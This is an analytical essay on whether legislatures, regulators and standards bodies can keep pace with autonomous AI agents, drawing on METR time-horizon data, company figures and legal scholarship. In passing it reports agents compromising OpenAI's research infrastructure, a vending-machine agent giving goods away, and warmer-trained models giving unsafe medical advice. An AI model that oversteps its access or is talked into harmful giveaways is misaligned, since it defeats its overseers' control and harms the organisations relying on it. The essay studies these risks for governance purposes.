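# Autonomous AI agents on the internet and whether human institutions can keep pace

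## What AI agents are and what it means for institutions to keep pace

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, using tools such as web browsers, program code and payment systems. If someone asks for a cheap flight, an agent may buy the ticket rather than just list suggestions as a chatbot would. Legislatures, courts and companies wrote most of their rules assuming that people take such actions themselves or spell them out in advance for a machine to repeat. Software now makes more of these choices, and informed people disagree about whether those institutions can adapt quickly enough.

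The question became practical for ordinary consumers in 2026. By August, Google's search assistant had begun to complete hotel reservations itself (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). In September, Booking.com introduced Lola, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to Dent (2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). By November, United Airlines had instead banned agents from booking flights for its customers (Stoltz, 2026, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*). Travel is a low-stakes use of agents. Others write software, probe networks for weaknesses, trade and support military decisions, where a mistake can do much more harm.

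### How an agent works

Suppose someone tells an agent to get her to Lisbon by Friday evening for less than $400 and leaves the steps to the agent. The agent plans to find flights, compare them, book one and pay. For the first step, it picks a tool, perhaps an airline's search interface, sends a query and checks the results against her deadline and budget. If every direct flight costs $500, it changes the plan and tries a connecting flight or a nearby airport. It repeats this loop of planning, choosing a tool, acting and checking the result for the booking and the payment. It stops when it receives a confirmation, gives up or asks for help.

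FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes how four companies ran nearly this task with a real airline in November 2026. An agent from the company Booked AI fetched live fares through Travelport, which distributes airline tickets. The user reviewed and approved the flight and price. The agent then started the payment with a token that stood in for the card number, which a third company kept in a vault the agent couldn't access. Mastercard's system linked the user's approval to the transaction and would have stopped the payment if the two didn't match. The booking went through and the ticket was issued only after these steps. The companies presented this as a demonstration and gave no date for a public launch. Mastercard (2026) had announced a similar pilot in Thailand in April, in which an agent booked a ride from a Bangkok airport.

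A person can still ignore a chatbot's wrong sentence, but an agent's flawed plan may run to completion and take effect before anyone notices the flaw. Tang and Saadé (2026) make this point in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a well-known example. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. A second version, with improved models, did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Those models are now well out of date and the sums were trivial, but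 software that does one step well and fails oddly at the next is harder to supervise than software that fails the same way every time.

### What counts as an agent

A chatbot produces text, and the reader has to take any action. A fixed script can act, but it only follows steps that a programmer wrote. For example, a script that checks one airfare each morning and sends an email when it drops won't start checking trains as well. A web crawler fetches pages in bulk, for a search index or to train an AI model, and usually isn't doing a task for a particular person.

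Trading algorithms are harder to distinguish from AI agents because they have moved large sums for years without step-by-step human approval. In one sense, they hold more power than any travel agent. According to Tang and Saadé, they differ from AI agents in working toward a fixed objective within a tightly bounded set of actions. An observer could list most of their permitted actions and likely failures when they were designed, but nobody can do this for an agent that interprets a loose instruction, creates its own sub-tasks and combines tools as it goes.

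Some systems are borderline cases. A travel company might write a program that always searches, then ranks, then emails the customer, and uses a language model only to read the request and word the email. Anthropic calls this a workflow, because code fixes the steps, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. The program would become an agent if the model could choose whether to search again or try a different site. Vendors call both kinds agents, so counts of "deployed agents" are somewhat suspect.

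Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which arguably includes a thermostat. The paper finds autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, in all seven definitions and treats it as a matter of degree, using a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. That seems right, and it means that whether a system counts as an agent will matter less for governance than how autonomous it is.

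### The internet's older assumption

People have always used the internet through software. In 2020 the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the network's technical standards, said those standards should serve "end users", meaning human beings, whether they use the internet directly or have software represent them (Nottingham, *The Internet is for End Users*). Web standards call the browser a "user agent", and the W3C TAG, the architecture group of the web's main standards body, holds that each user agent serves its user and owes that user duties. But a browser mostly relays choices that a person has already made.

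Most online systems assume that each request comes from a person or an identifiable service. People log in to accounts, devices have registered owners, and scripts belong to somebody. According to the documentation for the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an open standard that Google announced in 2025, today's payment systems assume that a human is directly clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

The assumption was never entirely true. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) notes that automated programs already account for a large fraction of traffic to many sites. Well-behaved crawlers identify themselves by name and follow robots.txt, a file in which a site states what bots may visit. But anyone can fake the name, and the file has no means of enforcement, as *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) points out. It adds that "bot vs. human" is probably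 an unhelpful binary, since some bots now work exclusively for one person. For example, when an agent shops through its owner's account, the shop's records show the owner.

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is developing a way for bots to prove their identity cryptographically. The charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* set April 2026 as the target for the main specifications, but in September the group's page still listed no document beside that milestone. The charter also excludes authentication of the end user, so even a finished standard would identify the agent but not the person behind it, leaving the question of who is responsible partly unanswered.

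### Machine agency, institutions and keeping pace

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Its *delegated authority* is the set of permissions the principal gives it, such as access to accounts, money or weapons. Both terms come from an old body of law about people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls this arrangement an "ancient device for getting business done". A human agent in the legal sense can bind the principal to a contract. Computer scientists use the word more loosely, and calling a program an agent does not determine its legal position.

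An agent's authority can vary while its ability stays the same. Under AP2, a user can give the same model either a signed "closed" mandate, which approves one finalised purchase at one price, or a signed "open" one, which sets a budget and other limits and lets the agent buy later with nobody present. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to know in each case: which agent is acting and for whom, exactly what the principal authorised, for how long, and whether anyone can revoke that authority.

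*Machine agency* is the share and weight of actions that software chooses for itself. Its three measures are what agents can do, how many are running, and how much authority they hold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework covers a single system in more detail, but it does not account for the difference between one booking agent and ten million. The term does not imply that software is conscious. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example, a robot can cross a room and do complicated work there without humanlike beliefs about the room. Komaitis and Chowdhury also warn against confusing operational autonomy with moral or legal agency, and they say the risk comes from people who give capable systems consequential permissions.

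An *institution* is a lasting body or set of rules that constrains conduct, such as a legislature, regulator, court, standards body, insurer or treaty. Institutions *keep pace* if they detect and correct serious harm before it becomes irreversible or too hard to undo. This definition depends on results, so the age of a law is a poor guide to whether institutions are keeping pace.

An old law can be adequate for a new technology. The US Federal Trade Commission, whose powers rest on a 1914 statute, brought a case against Rite Aid over facial recognition in its pharmacies. In *FTC v. Rite Aid*, which Tang and Saadé discuss, the commission signalled that a large company cannot escape responsibility for harm from a technology by blaming the vendor's design. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, similarly finds that international obligations written without AI in mind already matter for agents, though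 they fall short in places. But adequate wording isn't enough if enforcement is slow. Rite Aid used the software from 2012 to 2020, and the commission acted in December 2023.

A new rule can miss entirely. In April 2026 three US banking regulators issued guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, as *

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that guidance for banks leaves out AI agents, although each bank remains responsible for governing them. Even when it was new, the guidance gave banks almost no help in controlling their agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that even where rules do cover agents, institutions may comply on paper without having real control, because agents cannot reliably explain themselves.

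The European Union's AI Act has only partly kept pace with agents. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents meet its definition of an AI system but do not necessarily count as "high-risk", the category that carries most of the duties. Lawmakers have since postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also places obligations on the companies that make the most powerful underlying models. Gardhouse and colleagues see a weakness in its tacit assumption that a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is on the market.

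### The argument that institutions will be outrun

The pessimistic case has four premises.

1. Machine agency is growing quickly.
2. Institutions adapt more slowly, for reasons that will last.
3. In the gap, harm occurs or dependence sets in that nobody can readily undo.
4. Nothing else closes the gap in time.

Therefore machine agency will outrun the institutions meant to govern it.

The conclusion needs all four. Law lags behind most new technologies, and the delay does little damage where mistakes are easy to reverse. The argument may also hold in one field and fail in another, so a single verdict for all agents is probably the wrong goal.

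Slower gains in ability would count against the first premise, and so would principals keeping authority to themselves. The November ticket trial is a small example, since a person still approved the purchase even though the agent could do the whole job. If such approval steps survive as the products spread, machine agency will grow more slowly than ability. Tang and Saadé cite a survey that suggests otherwise, in which 96% of technology professionals called agents a growing security risk, yet 98% of organisations planned to expand their use. However, the survey came from SailPoint, which sells identity security, and plans are weaker evidence than deployments.

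For the second premise, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts capabilities that improve from month to month with major legislation that takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In its example of what can go wrong in the meantime, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it runs. The premise depends largely on the words "for reasons that will last", so one emergency order after a scandal would do little to refute it. Repeated action within days or weeks would be much stronger evidence against it, if the bodies responsible had the staff and legal powers to do it again. Private institutions also complicate the premise, because a company such as United can change its terms without waiting for a legislature.

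Speed alone does not establish the third premise. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading temporarily wiped out roughly $1 trillion in market value, but prices stabilised within minutes. A record of serious incidents that ended in full recovery would weaken the premise considerably. Dependence is harder to observe, since nothing breaks while it builds up. A firm that lays off the staff who made its bookings may find a year later that switching off a faulty agent costs more than keeping it running. Useful evidence would come from firms that have switched their agents off, in a drill or an emergency, and carried on working.

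The fourth premise is the most ambitious because it has to rule out every alternative. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared technical systems that would trace actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Mastercard already does part of this by matching payments to approvals before the money moves. Investigators may also use agents to sift logs and trace attacks, though Tang and Saadé expect attackers to respond by planting false clues. It would be strong evidence against the premise if such controls were widely adopted and measurably reduced harm, or if slower deployment gave regulators time to catch up. Controls that bind only agents whose owners agree to them would be much weaker evidence, since criminals have no reason to enrol.

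## How quickly agents are gaining ability, numbers and authority

The first premise of the pessimistic case is that machine agency is growing quickly. Agents' ability, numbers and authority can grow separately. For example, one enthusiast can register thousands of weak agents in an afternoon. Researchers have fairly good data on ability but poor counts of agents, and much of what outsiders know about authority comes from AI companies describing their own staff.

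### Ability, in hours of human work

METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR sets out the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The AI agent then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the outcomes, which for a task of human length *t* has the form

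P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The numbers *a* and *b* differ from model to model. A model's time horizon is the *t* at which its curve crosses 50%, where log *t* = *a*/*b*. METR also reports the shorter *t* at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. Their chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, it always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is a newcomer, such as a contractor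 on the first day, who needs longer than someone who already knows the project.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, which still have checkable answers.

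If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow roughly tenfold a year. Over the 20 months since March 2025, the best horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours, which is a slower rate of one doubling every 4.2 months, or about sevenfold a year. At the faster rate, it would now be about 47 hours.

The figures of one hour and 27 hours need not agree, mainly because they come from different sets of tasks. METR had seen this effect in January, when it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. The doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

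A trend estimated from two end points is also noisy. The one-hour figure is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its confidence interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 32 minutes gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and starting from 106 gives 5.1 months. Both 3.6 and 4.2 months fall within that range, so the difference between them may not be meaningful.

METR needed the harder tasks because models could already do nearly all of the old ones. By May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on five of them and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the result for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach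 24 hours by year's end, but by March she thought that much too low. November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, although the tasks are different.

Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour estimate could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

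The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also make it much harder for AI or barely harder at all. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the early gains on METR's chart somewhat less impressive, but it does not account for the growth since March 2025, which came after time horizons had passed 30 minutes.

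A more serious limit is that the gains depend on the kind of task. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. There is no similarly quick way to tell whether a model has chosen a good research direction.

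METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at judgment tasks too, and METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Nobody has a reliable doubling time for such tasks. Much of what institutions worry about, such as whether an agent will notice that an instruction is unwise, resembles these tasks more than it resembles debugging.

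### Counting agents

The closest thing to a count of agents online comes from companies that carry or filter web traffic. In its 2025 *Bad Bot Report*, the security company Imperva estimated that automated traffic made up 51% of all web traffic in 2024, exceeding human traffic for the first time in a decade. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in its review of 2025 that AI bots other than Google's main crawler made about 4% of the requests it saw for web pages. Both companies sell tools for blocking or managing bots, so they have a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Their figures may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check how either company decides that a visitor is a machine.

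Both figures include bots that are not agents. Imperva's 51% includes search crawlers, price scrapers and password-guessing scripts, and most of Cloudflare's 4% was crawling to collect training data. The closest category to agents is bots that fetch a page because a user has just asked for something. That traffic grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 but remained a small part of the 4%. Both companies may also miss agents that pass for their human owners. Both figures predate the AI travel agents that companies introduced in 2026, so they probably undercount agents by now, though it is hard to guess by how much.

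Account totals are an even less reliable measure of agent numbers than traffic. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and within days showed about 1.5 million agent accounts. The security company Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone and learned from it that about 17,000 people ran those accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register and had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI, so a person could use a short script to impersonate many agents.

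The 1.5 million figure counts registrations, so an agent that posted once and never ran again counts as much as one that ran all day. The 17,000 figure is more useful for deciding who is responsible. It also matters for risk, because 90 agents following one person's instructions are likely to make the same mistake together. Treating them as 90 independent actors would overstate how many people have adopted agents and understate how much harm one bad instruction could do.

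Working time is a better unit, though few organisations publish it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for the company's research organisation. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was below the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That is fast growth, although an hour of running time does not necessarily produce as much as an hour of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was spending more than $600 a day on agents at list prices in August, and OpenAI's November figure was $2,400. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

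### What agents may do unattended

OpenAI's researchers delegate a good deal of work to agents, which increasingly finish it alone. The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

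These figures reflect both ability and authority, because a researcher has to hand over the task and the agent has to finish it. Longer tasks needed more supervision. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

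Agents' authority can also shrink overnight while their ability stays the same. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which they trained, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

Google's evidence suggests closer supervision. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. That category is broad, since "steer" could cover anything from one correction to hours of rewriting. The remaining 12% of changes is also a lot of code at a company of Google's size, though a person may have reviewed some of them.

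Google DeepMind also reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true. AI may do much of the work behind each new model without changing the overall rate of improvement, because the company is also spending more on computing and the remaining human steps take as long as before. The interview is more recent, but an executive's statement is weaker evidence than a measured index.

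A small demonstration at Google shows that an agent can work unattended without having the authority to act on its results. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026), an agent spent 11 hours alone searching for ways to speed up a large open-source program. Engineers then reviewed its six proposed changes, shipped two and rejected four. The two they shipped cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions. If the agent had been authorized to ship changes itself, it would have put all six into software that other companies build on.

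### Does adoption set the pace?

The best objection to the first premise is that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its capabilities grow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, though they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. A company has to redesign jobs, connect old systems and decide who answers for errors before it can give an agent real authority, and a better model does little to reduce that work. The researchers also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, time horizons could double several times while machine agency as a whole grew only as fast as workplaces ordinarily change.

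The companies' own data are good evidence that METR-style estimates overstate the length of tasks agents can complete reliably. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for the same models. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For September's best models, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times the level inside OpenAI. That implies agents there succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

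The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a general index of capability. He acknowledges criticisms that the index may be a poor guide and that some of the tasks staff set may be impossible. His data also leave out Anthropic, which has published less. The gap looks smaller at 50% success. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon inside OpenAI of perhaps two hours, compared with METR's 27 hours. That difference is still large, and about what one would expect for real workplace tasks with unclear goals and no automatic scoring.

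How much this weakens the first premise depends on whether the gap is stable. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at 3.6 months each. If agents improve at real work as fast as they do on the benchmark, then in mid-2028 they will be able to do roughly the same length of real work as they can do on METR's tasks now. That delay would be useful to a regulator but short by the standards of legislation. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, although it is more direct evidence about real work than any benchmark provides.

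Organisations can also change faster than the objection suggests. OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of agents to daily use in well under a year, but this is close to the easiest case, since the staff build the tools, the work is mostly code and money is plentiful. A hospital or a tax office will take longer. So the first premise holds for software work at the leading AI companies but is still a forecast for most other organisations.

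Where a few users can do serious harm, the ability and price of agents are better guides to how quickly misuse can grow than the typical firm's adoption rate. The people behind Moltbook's accounts didn't need a board's approval to run 90 agents each, and a criminal with a capable model doesn't have to satisfy a compliance department. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is much stronger for the ordinary commercial uses that make up most of the economy.

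Their argument also applies to regulators and courts, which are organisations with old systems, fixed budgets and staff who need training. If organisational change is slow everywhere, it delays both the spread of agents and the response to them. That somewhat weakens the first premise and strengthens the second.

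## Why law and regulation usually follow technology

The second premise of the pessimistic case is that institutions adapt more slowly than machine agency grows, for lasting reasons. Scholars have made similar claims about other technologies for a century. They disagree about what causes the delay, which matters because some causes would be much easier to remove than others.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

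In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term *cultural lag* for the delay between a change in material conditions, such as new machinery, and the adjustment of related customs and laws. His main example was industrial accidents. Factory work grew much more dangerous after the American Civil War, but existing negligence law left injured workers without adequate compensation, as Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change* explains. Workers' compensation, which pays for injuries almost automatically, suited the new conditions better. Germany had such a scheme in 1884, so American states could have copied one long before they did.

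Ogburn thought part of the delay came from most state legislatures meeting only every two years. He also noticed that the people who needed the change were a minority. Factory workers suffered the injuries, but representatives of the whole population had to pass the law, and many of their voters stood to pay for it and gain nothing.

The idea's weak point is measurement, because someone has to decide when the adjustment should have started. Ogburn judged that the United States began conserving its forests at least 25 years late, but he admitted that both ends of that period were hard to date. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective, though many intellectuals kept using it. A claim that AI law is "five years behind" also depends on a judgment about when the law should have started to adapt.

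In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, also pointed out that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know what the harms will be and can still change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains why these two conditions rarely hold together. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much else depends on the technology that control is "costly and slow". This problem, called the *Collingridge dilemma*, implies that faster lawmaking wouldn't be enough, since a legislature that could act overnight in 1908 still wouldn't have known what to require of the motor car.

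Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, asked what people mean when they say that law has fallen behind. She found four different complaints:

1. *A need for special rules.* People want the state to ban, restrict or encourage something that used to be impossible, such as in vitro fertilisation.
2. *Uncertainty.* Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies. Lawmakers in 1800 had no reason to define "mother", because no woman could yet carry another woman's genetic child.
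3. *Poor targeting.* An existing rule catches conduct it should leave alone, or misses conduct it should cover.
4. *Obsolescence.* The reason for a rule disappears. Some American states let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had built a proper fence, which protected the open range while fencing was expensive. Then barbed wire made it cheap to fence large areas, and the statutes no longer kept the range open.

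These problems need different remedies. A court can resolve legal uncertainty in a single case, but usually only a legislature can impose a ban. Many inventions cause none of these problems, including the electric can opener, which is Bennett Moses's example.

The *pacing problem* is the usual modern name for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Marchant (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that the gap is widening because technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. He described legislation as often gridlocked and regulation as frequently ossified. This leaves some problems under outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight. According to ASU News' *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight*, the book containing his chapter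 also proposed remedies, including voluntary "soft law" and an international framework convention.

In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but distinguishing them is useful. More legislative staff and fewer procedural hurdles would ease the pacing problem but would do little about the Collingridge dilemma, which requires earlier evidence or technologies that are easier to change.

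### Observing, interpreting and responding

*Governance lag* is the time from a technology's use to an effective public response. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes it as the slowness of public institutions to observe, interpret and respond to a technology's effects. His subject is AI in robots and other machines, but the division works for software agents too:

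governance lag = time to observe + time to interpret + time to respond

Institutions keep pace if they complete all three stages before the harm is too hard to undo. If the stages overlap, the total time is somewhat less than the sum of their lengths.

Liu's own formal scheme is slightly different, with an observational lag, an institutional lag and a "distributive" lag, which is the delay before help reaches the workers and regions that lost out. He counts the lag as over when there is a new enforceable obligation, a formal regulatory review or funded support, but not when there is only a public statement or a preliminary consultation. He adds that speed can mislead where reporting is patchy. For example, a regulator could act within a week on every incident it hears about and still be far behind if it hears about only one in 20. Liu acknowledges that data on general-purpose robots are thin,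 so his paper is an argument about what may happen.

Changes in how work is done can be hard to observe. In Liu's example, robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while the staff keep picking and packing. Employment statistics don't change, because everyone still has a job. Similarly, a travel firm could hand most of its bookings to AI agents without any public record of it.

Secrecy makes the lag worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers know which safety problems arose in development and how their models did on internal tests, but outsiders often don't. Leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than any the public can try. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets or security. But even full disclosure would not reveal harms that appear only in use. In one experiment described in the report, researchers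 trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Someone then has to interpret the evidence. Expertise is scarce, and Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research. Experts also can't reliably explain why a model produced a given output, so one may see a strange failure as a fluke and another as a warning. A regulator deciding how much to let agents do unsupervised would first have to judge whether benchmarks overstate agents' reliability at real work by a factor of 30 or more.

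Even when officials agree on a problem, several people can usually stop or delay a new rule. A bill may fail in committee or in either chamber, or the executive may veto it. Lobbying also shapes the rules that pass. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses the standard economic argument that a few firms with a lot at stake organise better than a public in which each person has a little at stake. He expects the largest technology companies to help write the rules meant to constrain them.

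Court challenges add more time. American agencies must follow elaborate procedures to make a rule and then defend it against lawsuits, so they increasingly rely on guidance and informal enforcement instead of making rules. Scholars of administrative law call this *ossification*. An agent built in one country may also cause harm in another, and companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest. International agreement would help, but Bengio and colleagues note that it takes long negotiations and leaves countries less room to experiment.

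Governments can address some of these causes by hiring experts and requiring disclosure, and China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures such as incident reporting and safety disclosures. Vetoes and court review will probably last longer. They exist partly to slow governments down, which protects people from hasty or unlawful rules, and a democracy is unlikely to give them up for AI policy. If the premise is right that some reasons will last, they are mostly in the response stage.

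### One law, measured in doublings

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 39 months later, in August 2024. METR's latest estimate is that the time horizon of AI agents doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 1,800 in 39 months. At METR's older estimate of seven months, cited in *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the data, it would grow by a factor of about 48.

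| Doubling time | Doublings in 39 months | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 10.8 | about 1,800-fold |
| 7 months | 5.6 | about 48-fold |

The two rates differ by a factor of less than two, but the results differ by a factor of 38 because the growth is exponential. If the European Union had passed the Act in half the time, the horizon would still have grown about 43-fold at 3.6 months per doubling. That is close to the growth over the full 39 months at the slower rate, so the choice of rate matters about as much as halving the time it takes to legislate.

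The slower rate better fits the years when lawmakers wrote the Act, since *METR Time Horizons* puts growth before 2024 at roughly threefold a year. The 1,800-fold figure would apply to a similar law that began its passage now, and only if the current pace held for more than three years. Starting from today's 27 hours, it implies tasks that would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. METR has no tasks of that length, and it's unclear what a 50% success rate on them would mean. The same analysis forecast a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, yet METR's November estimate of the doubling time was still 3.6 months.

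The calculation illustrates a mismatch between two speeds. It is not a forecast, and it doesn't measure how outdated the Act is. A threshold for training compute can become outdated quickly, but a duty to keep records remains just as useful when agents can do longer tasks. The lag also continued beyond the 39 months, because many of the Act's duties apply only later.

### Reasons to doubt the premise

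Dickinson accepts that legislatures and agencies are slow, and sees this as a reason to ask less of them. In his view, the general law of fraud, injury and contract covers new products without amendment. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. This argument is persuasive for much of the harm that agents might do. If someone uses a shopping agent to cheat sellers, a court doesn't need an AI statute to hold that person liable.

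But a general duty saves only the time it takes to write a new rule. Victims still have to notice the harm, trace it and prove who caused it. Responsibility for an agent may also be spread across the model's developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. The Rite Aid case took years even though the US Federal Trade Commission already had the powers it needed.

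There is also a limit to how general a useful rule can be. In an example from Bennett Moses, a law that requires anti-lock brakes would exclude other brakes that work just as well. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance would treat all brakes alike, but it would exclude a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A duty to "act so as to preserve human life" would never go out of date, but it would give a car maker almost no guidance on what to build, so someone would have to add details that would go out of date.

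Another objection is that delay has benefits. It gives researchers time to collect evidence and voters time to understand a reform before they have to live under it. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The AI Act benefited from its slow passage, because lawmakers used the negotiations to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft lacked. However, waiting produces evidence only if someone can gather it, and secrecy often prevents that. Waiting is also a bad choice when the harm can't be undone.

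Early rules can also lock in mistakes. Dickinson argues that they may fix a technology in its first design, discourage experiments and protect the companies already in the market. Collingridge had a similar worry about technologies themselves, and his remedy was to prefer decisions whose errors people can discover quickly and correct easily. Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma far more than they engage with his work, so the remedy may be less well known.

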